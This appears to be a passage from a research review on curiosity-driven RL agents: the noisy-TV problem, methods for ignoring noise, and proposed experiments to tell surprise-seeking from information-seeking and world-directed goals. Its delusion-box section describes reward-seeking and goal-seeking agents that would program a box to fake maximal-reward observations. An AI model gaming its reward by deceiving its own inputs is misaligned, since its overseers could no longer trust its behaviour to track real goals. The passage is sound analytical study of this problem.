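When the two weights are equal, the agent gets no reward from noise. A smaller $\eta$ makes noise attractive, and a larger one makes the agent avoid it. The distances the agents covered in Mario fit this prediction.

| $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Predicted reward from noise | Distance without noisy TV | Distance with noisy TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
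| 2 | 0.1 | $-19e$ | 598 | 641 |
| 2 | 1 | $-e$ | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.5e$ | 568 | 516 |
| 2 | 10 | $0.8e$ | 1,092 | 451 |

The television reduced the distance only in the two settings where noise should still be rewarded. The formula does less well in the grid worlds. With both weights at 1, the agent visited 85 states without the television and only 5 with it. The researchers found that the network tended not to predict variance from such sparse images. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raised the number of states visited with the television to 92. They acknowledge that the method may not subtract the right amount, and that its noise estimates may be less reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent tends to go.

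For their main experiments in Mario, the researchers set $\eta$ to 2 and $\lambda$ to 1 to penalize randomness. The agent therefore seeks errors it can learn from but avoids noise. An observer who saw it leave a television immediately might wrongly conclude that its goal did not concern its own uncertainty.

They also found a noise source that nobody had added. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with features trained to reveal its own actions kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. When the researchers subtracted the expected noise from the agent's reward, it no longer did this.

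### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's remedy rewards improvement in the model. A simple version compares the model's error on an observation before and after it learns from that observation, but this can reward noise too. Suppose a model predicts the coin with a number between 0 and 1, and after each flip moves that number a fifth of the way towards the outcome. Its error on that flip always falls by a fifth. For a fair coin the average error is 0.5, so the agent earns an average of 0.1 per flip however long it stays. The model is only adjusting to the latest flip, and later flips undo the change.

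Learning progress monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, avoids this by testing the model on new observations. An error model $g$ learns to forecast how wrong the previous version of the forward model would have been, and the reward is the difference between this forecast and the current version's error:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \ln(\mathrm{MSE}_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the forecast of the logarithm of the old error, and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current mean squared error. If learning has halved the error, the reward is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Once the model has learned the average outcome of a noise source, new versions of the model predict no better than old ones, so the average reward is zero.

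Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of information gain, and is zero only when information gain is zero. One assumption is that the noise follows a bell curve of the same width everywhere, and they say the case without it is difficult to analyse. The proof also requires the old error to be an expected value, because comparing with one particular earlier model could give a negative reward to an agent that had learned something. In practice, the method can fail when the model hardly improves between two updates, because a difficult but learnable pattern then looks the same as noise.

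### The 2025 comparison

Hou and colleagues first compared methods on handwritten digits, without an agent. The same image always followed an image of a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed an image of a 1. They recorded the reward each method gave in the two cases over 600 training steps. With learning progress monitoring, both rewards reached zero after about 150 steps. Aleatoric subtraction, the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, took about 400 steps. Until then, it would have led an agent to prefer the random digits. EDT, which rewards states that are far from anything in the agent's memory of the current episode, continued to give more reward for the random digits.

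The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, and the researchers averaged ten runs for each method. Without noise, EDT visited the most places, at 1,276. Learning progress monitoring visited the most in the other two conditions, with 1,434 when a wall in the middle room showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The other methods all did worse with noise, especially when the agent triggered it. Learning progress monitoring's reported average across the three conditions is 1,348, which implies about 1,269 without noise. A wall of random pixels is unlikely to have helped it explore, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

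The third test used Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited, averaging over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Setting it above zero froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Method | What it rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
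|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | Improvement in the model | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% | 33% |
| EDT | Distance from remembered states | 82% | 54% | 35% |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar observations | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Aleatoric subtraction | Error beyond the expected noise | 33% | 13% | 60% |
| EME | A scaled distance between states | 89% | 32% | 64% |
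| Inverse-dynamics features | Error in features that reveal the action | 91% | 13% | 86% |

Learning progress monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four other methods covered more ground without noise. Its lead over the ensemble when noise was present is also uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across only five runs.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of fixation here because the control that produces noise also stops the car. An agent that chose its setting at random, with values above and below zero equally likely, would stop the car half the time even if it weren't attracted to noise. To diagnose the agent's goal, we would need to know how often it chose the noise and whether this changed as it learned.

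The researchers also gave three Atari games idle actions that produced random photographs. Learning progress monitoring scored highest in four of the six comparisons (each game with and without noise), and the noise never reduced its score by more than 5%. EME had the best score in ordinary Space Invaders but scored nothing in the noisy version.

### Two methods from 2026

Joseph and colleagues developed conditional information gain for agents that plan by imagining short sequences of actions. It rewards disagreement between models, but subtracts whatever earlier steps in the imagined sequence would already have revealed:

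$$r_t = \ln\left(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_t^{\top} \tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}_t\right)$$

$K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is the estimated noise, summed over the $d$ numbers that the models predict. The vector $\mathbf{k}_t$ measures how much this disagreement overlaps with the disagreement at earlier steps, and the matrix $\tilde K_{<t}$ contains the overlaps among the earlier steps, with the noise added along its diagonal. Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the estimated noise is 0.1. The reward for the first step is $\ln 1.1 = 0.10$. The second step has the same reward if its disagreement is unrelated to the first, but if it only repeats the first, its reward is $\ln(1.1 - 1/1.1) = -1.66$. At a noise source where the models agree, the reward is $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$, the lowest possible value in this example.

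Joseph and colleagues describe both the method and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards disagreement alone, as immune to noise by construction. They tested seven methods on twelve tasks, five of which included noise that the agent could trigger. In three grid-world tasks, an otherwise useless "drop" action produced random colours. The two methods they describe as immune still completed these tasks regularly, while the other five almost never did.

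Results in other environments were less clear. In a maze explored by a simulated four-legged robot, Plan2Explore covered less ground when the robot could change the colours of the walls, so it wasn't fully immune to noise. Conditional information gain kept nearly all of its coverage. In a button puzzle where pressing the centre button changed the colours of a robot arm, random network distillation kept most of its coverage, even though it had failed in the grid worlds. One hybrid method did better with the noise than without it, which the researchers could not explain.

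*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the improvement in a model's predictions for everything the agent has visited. Without discounting, this total telescopes, as it does for information gain. Each visit contributes the error at the time minus the error that will remain at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors left after each update. The reward is

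$$r_t = e_t - c_t$$

where $e_t$ is the current error and $c_t$ is the critic's estimate. The critic was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000. *Curiosity-Critic* describes how mistakes correct themselves. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays too high and the agent keeps returning. Each visit gives the critic more data, until its estimate rises and the agent leaves. An agent of this kind can therefore become stuck for a while without staying permanently.

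The estimate also includes errors that the model is too limited to reduce. This makes the agent avoid patterns that a more capable model could learn, so what counts as noise depends partly on the learner. So far, researchers have tested the method only in the grid world.

| Reward | Late steps in the noisy half | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | About 100% | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, using the picture | 99% | 6.84 |
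| One-step learning progress | 68% | 2.94 |
| Error minus noise, estimated separately for each cell | 68% | 1.91 |
| None (random movement) | 57% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, using the position | 47% | 2.22 |
| Rarely visited cells | 41% | 5.59 |
| Error minus noise, estimated by the critic network | 29% | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 5% | 1.74 |

### Reading an agent's departure from noise

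Most of these fixes replace one goal about the agent's beliefs with another. They reward disagreement between models, error beyond the expected noise, or learning progress. All three depend on what the agent's models have learned, and none rewards a particular state of the world. If an agent leaves a noise source, that is therefore evidence that it isn't seeking surprise, but much weaker evidence that it cares about the world.

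Staying at a noise source can also mislead an observer. The ensembles that got stuck in Mario had a reward designed to capture epistemic uncertainty, but they estimated that uncertainty badly. An observer who concluded that they sought surprise would have been wrong about the reward, though right that it concerned the agent's beliefs. For random network distillation, it is doubtful both that the agent seeks surprise and that its reward concerns its beliefs.

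A yes-or-no test would also misclassify agents that spend only part of their time at noise. In the grid world, an agent moving at random spent 57% of its late steps in the noisy half. If any higher share counted as fixation, the agent that estimated noise separately for each cell would be classed as fixated, at 68%, even though it learned the predictable cells almost as well as the best agents. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent 41% of its late steps in the noisy half, so it would not be classed as fixated, although it learned far less than the random agent.

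The change over time is more informative. Early in training, the surprise-seeking agent spent 89% of its steps in the noisy half and the agent rewarded for one-step learning progress spent 85%, partly because both started there. By the end, the figures were about 100% and 68%. The two agents were therefore hard to tell apart early on, and the final figures alone don't show how strongly noise first attracted the agent that sought progress.

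An observer should therefore record the share of time the agent spends at the noise source in each successive period. A share that stays high suggests that the agent seeks surprise, or novelty if the pictures never repeat. A share that falls as the agent learns suggests that it seeks information or progress. Avoidance from the start could reflect a dislike of surprise, a penalty for noise or an unrelated goal. How quickly the share should fall depends on the learner. Even on the simple digits test, one method needed 150 steps and another 400. Before deciding that an agent has stayed too long, the observer needs to know how long it takes to lose interest in something equally complex that it can learn.

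## Designing the test by changing what the agent knows

The time an agent spends at a noise source doesn't show why it is there. To test whether its goal concerns its own beliefs, an experimenter can keep the pictures exactly the same and change only what the agent knows about them. If the goal does concern its beliefs, the agent should now treat the pictures differently, just as a surprise-seeking agent would lose interest in a television once it knew the order of the channels. If the goal concerns the state of the world or the agent's observations, its behavior should not change, because the world and the input to its sensors are the same as before.

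The design of a test built on this principle comes from reasoning. Researchers have tried parts of it, but only on artificial agents whose rewards they had written themselves.

### The same pictures, known and unknown

The strictest version of the test uses two recordings of the same pictures, each in a different random order. The experimenter makes two copies of the agent. One copy watches recording A until it can predict every picture, and the other does the same with recording B. Each copy then chooses between the two recordings. If something about recording A is attractive, both copies will prefer it. If the agent's goal is to be surprised or to learn, each copy will prefer the recording it doesn't know. The amount of training can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both copies.

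Gruaz, Modirshanechi and Brea, in *Merits of curiosity*, came closest to this with artificial agents. They simulated six intrinsic rewards in small worlds, each with 100 locations and four rooms joined by corridors. In the stochastic room, a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring location. The sink room had many one-way entrances, the source room had many one-way exits, and the last room had no special features. In one condition, the agents began with no knowledge and learned a model of the world over 10,000 steps. In the other, they had the true model from the start.

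The information-seeking agents explored well while they were learning, but moved at random when they had the true model. The surprise-seeking agents spent most of their time in the stochastic room, both once they had learned enough and when they had the true model.

Empowerment, another of the six rewards, reveals a weakness in the principle. It measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. While they were learning, the agents that sought empowerment mostly stayed in places they already knew, often the sink room. With the true model, they spent most of their time in the source room, where they had the most options. Their behaviour changed with their knowledge, even though control over one's surroundings is arguably a fact about the world. Similarly, an agent that wants coffee will change its route when it learns where the coffee is.

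The experimenter must therefore change only knowledge that is useless for any other goal. The order of pictures on a screen is suitable if nothing else depends on it, but the experimenter needs separate controls to check this.

Retraining a copy of the agent might also change its goal. A sequence model, a network trained to continue sequences, could avoid this because it can learn from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to compute rewards for exploration, by hiding one past observation from the model and measuring how much worse it then predicts later ones. If an agent chooses its actions from its history, an experimenter could similarly include the recording in that history or leave it out. The agent would have to handle an edited history sensibly, which Elmoznino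 and colleagues had to assume of their predictor.

### Four screens

Recordings can reveal that knowledge matters to an agent, but they don't separate surprise from information gain, because either goal makes an unfamiliar recording attractive until the agent has learned it. For that, the test needs true noise as well. A fuller version has four screens:

- a blank screen
- a varied loop that the agent has already learned
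- a new sequence that it could learn
- noise.

The moving screens should look as similar as possible. Seven pictures of eight tiles each are enough. With 1 for a lit tile and 0 for a dark one, they are 11110000, 11001100, 10101010, 11000011, 10100101, 10011001 and 10010110. Each picture has four lit tiles, so the brightness stays constant, and changing from any picture to any other switches exactly four tiles. The blank screen can be a uniform grey of the same average brightness.

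The noise screen picks each new picture at random from the six not already showing. The loop has 42 steps, arranged so that each picture follows each of the others exactly once. The new sequence follows the same rule in a different order. Over a long session, all three screens show each picture equally often, and each change from one picture to another equally often.

The loop and the noise differ only in their longer-range order. Each pair of successive pictures occurs once in the loop, so an agent that remembers the last two pictures can predict the next one. The loop is as unpredictable as the noise to an agent that remembers only the last picture.

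For an agent with enough memory, the noise brings $\ln 6 = 1.79$ nats of surprise per picture indefinitely, and the learned loop brings none. The new sequence brings 1.79 nats for each of its first 42 pictures, about 75 nats in all, and almost none after that. At first the agent can't tell the new sequence from noise. It finds out when two pictures it has already seen together come up again followed by a different picture, which takes about a dozen pictures on average.

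The table gives the predictions for an agent that can move freely between the screens and has nothing else to gain.

| Goal | Blank | Learned loop | New sequence | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Ignores it | Ignores it | Watches until it has learned the order | Watches throughout |
| Information gain | Ignores it | Ignores it | Watches until it has learned the order | Watches at first, then loses interest |
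| Novelty | Watches about an eighth of the time | Shares the rest among the moving screens | Same as the loop | Same as the loop |
| Less surprise | Watches throughout | Watches throughout | Avoids it unless it has learned the order | Avoids it throughout |
| Varied input | Ignores it | Watches throughout | Same as the loop | Same as the loop |
| A state of the world unrelated to the screens | No preference | No preference | No preference | No preference |

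The first two rows differ because expected surprise includes randomness that learning can't remove, as in the coin example. Elmoznino and colleagues prove this for a broad class of environments.

The novelty row follows from a calculation by Gruaz and colleagues, who show that an agent seeking novelty tends in the long run to visit all states equally often. There are eight pictures, including the grey one, so the agent spends about an eighth of its time on the blank screen. This assumes that the agent counts single pictures or pairs as states. If it counts longer runs of pictures as separate states, the noise will keep producing new ones.

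*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, by Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), contains the nearest published match to the four screens. They placed a simulated robot at the centre of a room, where it could only turn and look. Each quarter of the room contained a different display made of balls, and the robot could see only one display at a time. One ball stayed still, one moved back and forth, and one moved at random. The fourth display imitated living things, with balls that chased each other, reached for objects, played peekaboo or copied another ball. Each of these four behaviours had a strict version and a more random one.

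The copying display came close to matching noise with something learnable. One ball moved at random and the other repeated its path after a delay. The second ball's movements were just as irregular, but a robot that remembered the first ball's path could predict them.

To test for fixation, the researchers used a second room with three random displays and one lifelike one. They measured the ratio of the time the robot saw the lifelike display to the time it saw the random ones. They counted a reward as causing fixation if this ratio was more than two standard deviations below that of a robot turning at random. Prediction error caused fixation with all eight lifelike behaviours, disagreement between three models with seven, and random network distillation with four. Two rewards for learning progress never did. With the better of these, the robot often looked at the lifelike display early on,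 then looked at it less once it could predict it, which matches the prediction in the table for the new sequence.

The other progress reward compared the model with a version only one update older, and the two were often too similar to give a useful signal. With seven of the eight behaviours, the robots given this reward divided their attention about as evenly as robots that turned at random. An observer would probably have concluded that they had no interest in learning, although the researchers had rewarded them for it.

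### What the comparisons separate

The most important comparison is between the learned loop and the noise. Both show the same pictures and change equally often, so an agent that likes flicker has no reason to prefer either, but an agent that seeks surprise has a strong and lasting reason to prefer the noise. Kim and colleagues' second room contained no ball with a familiar, regular movement, so their fixation counts don't include this comparison.

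The loop and the noise can reveal an agent that seeks surprise, but they can't distinguish an information-seeking agent from one whose goal has nothing to do with screens, because both would soon ignore them. The new sequence separates these two agents, because the information-seeking agent watches it until it has learned the order. If the experimenter then replaces it with another new order of the same pictures, that agent's interest should return. An agent that simply liked the place where the screen stood would not react to the replacement.

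The blank screen helps identify an agent that avoids surprise. Such an agent should divide its time between the blank screen and the loop, whereas one that dislikes flicker should choose only the blank screen. If the experimenter makes the surprise-avoiding agent watch the new sequence until it can predict what comes next, the agent should stop avoiding that screen.

An information-seeking agent may take a long time to lose interest in noise. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested agents in a grid world with patches of ice, where moves had random results, and lava, which ended the episode. The information-seeking agent discovered the most states, but it often risked ending the episode by trying to predict the ice perfectly, which made it slip into the lava.

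The researchers also tested an agent with a learned model, but calculated its information gain differently, by comparing its estimate of the current hidden state before and after each observation. This isn't the same as measuring what the agent learned about how the world works. A random picture can change the estimate every time, so the reward may not fade at a noise source. An agent described as seeking information might therefore match the surprise row of the table.

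### Setting up the session

Using a small, fixed set of pictures keeps novelty from being mistaken for surprise and makes it easier for a group of models to agree about the noise. If an agent ignores random sequences drawn from a set of seven pictures but fixates on static, its goal may be novelty, or it may be estimating its own uncertainty badly.

In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, agents that moved at random spent most of their time in the sink room because it was hard to leave. If the noise had been in that room, their behavior would have looked very much like fixation. All four screens should therefore be equally easy to reach and to leave, and should change places between sessions. An agent that moves at random provides a baseline for how much time at each screen is due to the layout alone.

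*Rewarding the agent for leaving.* An information-seeking agent that has learned everything may still return to the noise because it has no reason to be anywhere else. A small reward for being elsewhere removes this ambiguity. Raising the reward gradually also shows how much each screen is worth to the agent. Suppose an agent gets 0.2 for every change of picture, plus a tenth of its surprise in nats. It will leave the loop when the reward for being elsewhere exceeds 0.2, but it won't leave the noise until that reward exceeds 0.38. The difference of 0.18 is due to surprise alone, since the agent gets the same 0.2 for changes of picture at both screens.

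The session has to be long enough for the agent to learn the new sequence and lose interest in it. A perfect learner needs 42 pictures, but a neural network may need thousands. The time the agent took to learn the original loop is a reasonable guide, because the two sequences are equally complex. If learning the loop took 5,000 steps, we couldn't distinguish fixation from ordinary learning in a session of 5,000 steps, but we probably could in one of 50,000.

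If pressing a button changes the picture on the noise screen, a button should also advance the loop and the new sequence. Otherwise the agent might prefer the noise because it likes its actions to have effects. Running the test both with and without buttons would show whether this matters.

*What the agent has learned.* The comparison fails if the agent hasn't learned the loop. Some agents have a model whose predictions the experimenter can read directly. The experimenter can test others in a separate session that rewards the agent for choosing the next picture correctly. The agent should be right nearly every time on the loop and about one time in six on the noise. The experimenter can also place a reward outside the room to check whether the agent knows how to leave.

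Task scores are a poor substitute for measuring how long an agent watches the noise. In one set of experiments, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random pictures or static. A curious agent's score for reaching goals in a maze fell from 23.8 to between 6.9 and 10.5, depending on the type of noise. But the score of an agent with no curiosity reward also fell, from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6. The noise can't have attracted that agent through curiosity, so it probably just made the maze harder to see or learn.

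Agents can also differ little in score but greatly in how much attention they give to noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent rewarded by random network distillation with one trained to reach a specified goal. Adding a noisy television in one room reduced their success rates by about 11% and 8%. But the first agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room, even after it had found the goal. It also appeared to explore better, reaching 91% of the possible states compared with 36% for the other agent, because every state of the television counted as a new state.

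### Control over the agent's own input

The four screens change what an agent knows while its input stays the same. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, instead let the agent choose its input without changing the world. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent can program the box to replace the incoming observation with any other. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use it.

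The reward-seeking agent reads its reward from its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may be unsure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Relying on the box is worth at least $P$. If the box exists, ignoring it is worth $\bar r$, and otherwise it is worth at most 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

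$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when it has received a certain series of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but the box could produce the right observations in two, faking success is worth $P \times 2^{-2}$ and real success is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore use the box if $P$ is above 1/256.

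The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It makes fewer mistakes in learning that there is a box than in learning how the rest of the world works. Once it knows about the box, it can program the box to show something perfectly predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to bring about the history that it earlier estimated to be least probable, which rules out the most possible worlds. It wrote the box's program, so only the outside world can keep surprising it. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

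These arguments are informal. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) objects that the arguments about the first three agents, despite their formal notation, are not complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect, but do not show, that a version that has to learn the environment would behave similarly.

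The second argument also covers less than the term "goal-seeking" suggests, because it defines the goal entirely in terms of observations. It doesn't show that an agent with a goal about the state of the world would deceive itself. An agent that wants a television to be on might even avoid the box, since it needs to see whether the set has gone off.

Noise is the most serious problem for the argument about knowledge. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks entropy, like the agents that noise trapped in Aslanides's experiments, but Ring and Orseau assume that the environment is a program whose output depends only on the agent's actions, so it contains no noise. If the box contained a source of randomness, the agent could use it to supply itself with 1.79 nats per picture from the seven pictures indefinitely.

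*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says explicitly that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if the box's programs can't generate random ones. Practical agents often wouldn't meet that condition, even without true randomness. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power could predict the output of any program it wrote, including a pseudorandom number generator, but a neural network generally couldn't. Ring and Orseau also discuss an agent that scores a point whenever its prediction is wrong, and say that it can't use the box to maximize its score. With random choices among six pictures, it would score on five steps out of six.

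The box could be built in practice as a switch that feeds pictures directly into the agent's camera and leaves the room unchanged. Savinov and colleagues came close to this in some of their tests, where the agent could change the picture covering part of its view but couldn't remove it or choose what appeared. A better version would let the agent choose between the live view, a steady grey, the learned loop and noise. The next table gives the reasoned predictions, first without the noise option and then with it.

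| Goal | Switch without noise | Switch with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Keeps the live view while it is surprising | Chooses noise |
| Information gain | Keeps the live view while there is something to learn | Tries noise, then returns to the live view |
| Less surprise | Chooses grey or the loop | Chooses grey or the loop |
| Varied input | Chooses the loop | Chooses the loop or noise |
| A state of the world | Keeps the live view if it needs to see what it is doing | Same as without noise |

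Refusing false input is not evidence that an agent cares about the world, because agents that seek surprise or information also keep the live view when noise is not an option. Adding noise identifies the agent that seeks surprise. To distinguish the agent that seeks information from the one with a goal about the state of the world, the test must also offer something new to learn, such as another order of the seven pictures.

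The room also has to be safe, because an agent in danger might keep the live view whatever its goal. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which gives even an agent that prefers the box a reason to watch for danger. The experimenter should also let the agent try every setting of the switch beforehand, since an agent that doesn't know what the switch does can't reveal a preference by leaving it alone.

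## Telling curiosity from information sought as a means

An agent can spend a long time gathering information without having any goal that concerns its own beliefs. If it wants something in the world but can't observe everything, finding out more is often the best way to get what it wants. This instrumental information-seeking is probably the most common false positive in a test for belief-directed goals.

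*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) describes a language model that had to move a robot arm to a target while a faulty controller added the same error to every command. Fang and Ke prompted the model to run small experiments before planning, such as sending the arm to several places and measuring where it ended up. These experiments served the task, though someone who saw only the arm's movements might take them for curiosity. With Gemini Flash 2.0 as the language model, this method succeeded 80% of the time, and the four methods they compared it with each succeeded at most 6% of the time.

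### The tiger problem

In a standard example from Kaelbling et al. (1998), an agent faces two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a reward, and at first both arrangements are equally likely. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also lose 1 point to listen, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and a new round begins.

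If the agent hears the tiger once on the left, it believes with a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

A second sound from the left raises the belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2) = 0.97$, and opening the door becomes worthwhile. The belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of sounds from each side.

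| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

Kaelbling et al. found that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two, which takes about 2.7 sounds on average. Waiting for a lead of three would make each choice of door safer but delay the next round, earning about 0.98 points per step instead of 1.08. If the number of rounds is fixed, the agent has no reason to hurry and does better waiting for a lead of three.

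The first sound is worth obtaining, even though the agent's best move is to listen again whichever side it comes from. An experimenter who judged each observation separately might therefore call the first sound useless.

Poor clues also make the agent listen longer. When the sounds are right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, according to Kaelbling et al. That takes about 15 sounds on average. An observer who didn't know the sounds were clues could easily mistake this for fixation.

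### A channel that carries no clue

Suppose there is also a television beside the doors. For 1 point, the agent can see a picture from one of eight channels, chosen at random. Each picture has a probability of 1/8 wherever the tiger is, so a belief of 0.85 stays where it was:

$$\frac{\tfrac18 \times 0.85}{\tfrac18 \times 0.85 + \tfrac18 \times 0.15} = 0.85$$

An agent that wants only the reward behind the doors will never give up reward for this, but it will keep doing so for sounds, because they change what it should do.

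Suppose another agent wants the same reward but also values each nat of surprise at 2 points. Every picture brings it 2.08 nats, so it gains 3.2 points per look after the deduction for looking. It keeps looking at the pictures and ignores the doors, which would bring only about 2.1 points per step, even counting the surprise in the sounds and in what it finds. An agent that likes changing pictures will also keep looking if it values each change at more than about 1.14 points, since the picture changes seven times out of eight.

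An agent that wants information won't give anything up to watch if it already knows the channels and their odds. Detecting this goal again therefore takes a new sequence of pictures, this time one unrelated to the tiger.

### What information is worth

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information for an action. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action, minus what it can expect from the best alternative. Lidayan and colleagues define it instead for what the agent already knows, by splitting the value of its situation into two parts:

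$$V^*(s_t,h_t) = \underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_t) - V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

Here $V^*$ is the reward that an optimal agent can expect from now on, $s_t$ is the physical state, $h_t$ is the agent's history, and $h_0$ stands for having learned nothing yet. The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing. It is high next to a known reward and low at the edge of an icy cliff. The value of information is what the agent's history adds. Searching an empty part of a maze has this value because it leaves less to search, while watching television has none if the pictures can't help the agent earn more reward.

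Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 points per step. Going to a nearby bush loses the caterpillar 5 points. There is a 10% chance that the bush yields 150 points per step; otherwise it yields nothing. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, staying on the weed is worth 420. Checking the bush, and coming back if it is empty, is worth 600. The value of the information by the first definition is therefore 180, and the caterpillar needs no curiosity to make the trip.

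The two definitions can give values with different signs. The second gives finding the bush empty a value of −243, because the caterpillar's prospects there fall from 637 to 394. The first is more useful for designing a test, since an agent must decide whether to look before it knows if the news will be good.

Some agents with world-state goals don't gather information even when it would help them. Lidayan and colleagues point out that many common learning algorithms choose actions as though their beliefs will never change. Such an algorithm would value staying on the weed at 420 and moving to the bush for good at 280, so it would stay and never find out what the bush offers. Ignoring useful information is therefore weak evidence about what an agent wants.

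### Exploration learned from task reward

Lidayan and colleagues also trained the system on the two levers described earlier with no bonus, so that it earned reward only from the levers' payouts. The system didn't know which lever paid 90% of the time and which paid 10%. If a single pull pays, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that the lever is the good one, and if it doesn't, a 90% chance that the other lever is. The system learned to explore only as much as it needed to choose between the levers.

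Early in training, however, the agent tried too many levers, and the average number fell gradually. An observer of a half-trained version would have seen it gather information it had no good use for, and might have concluded that it was curious. Testing versions from several stages of training would help, because exploration that comes from incomplete training should shrink as training continues.

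In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tried to make exploring useless. They trained a small language model on a game with three levers, again using only task reward. Each lever's odds stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. In the scores below, 0 matches random play and 1 matches a player who always knows the best lever. Thompson sampling is a standard method that picks each lever with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one.

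| Average rounds before the odds change | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when nothing recurs. But they measured exploration mainly through the score, which would fall even if the agent kept exploring, because knowledge is worth less when it soon goes out of date. Thompson sampling explores by design, and its score fell in the same way. Counting uninformed choices directly would be better evidence.

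Another of their results complicates a test of goals. When they trained the model to optimize only for the current round, so that it gained nothing by learning for later rounds, it still varied its choices at first and varied them less as it gained experience. They suggest that its choices came to resemble Thompson sampling without any planning. An agent can therefore appear to explore even if it has no use for the information and doesn't want it.

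Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* that exploration benefits an agent only because the agent meets similar situations again. This suggests testing agents in situations that never recur, so that information has no later use. The experimenter also has to remove immediate uses, because the agent at the doors uses each sound within the same round.

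### Mistaking noise for a clue

An agent may watch a useless channel because it mistakenly believes the channel is informative, and it may watch for longer than it would watch a real clue. Suppose the agent at the doors believes that the first four channels appear 65% of the time when the tiger is on the left and 35% of the time when it is on the right. It will treat each picture as a weak clue and keep watching until one side leads by five. With real clues of that strength, this would take about 15 looks on average. Random pictures favour neither side, so the lead drifts back and forth and takes 25 looks on average to reach five.

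It then opens a door, 96% sure that the door is safe, and meets the tiger half the time. These failures can correct its mistaken belief that the pictures are clues. If the agent was 90% sure of this, one encounter with the tiger lowers its confidence to 44% and a second to 6%, counting only the evidence from the doors. But if it never sees the results of its choices, or never doubts that the pictures are clues, it can go on watching indefinitely.

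The agent's choice of door helps identify this error. An agent that treats the pictures as clues will choose by them, while one that merely enjoys surprise will choose by the sounds. An experimenter could replay the same sounds with different pictures and see whether the agent chooses a different door.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

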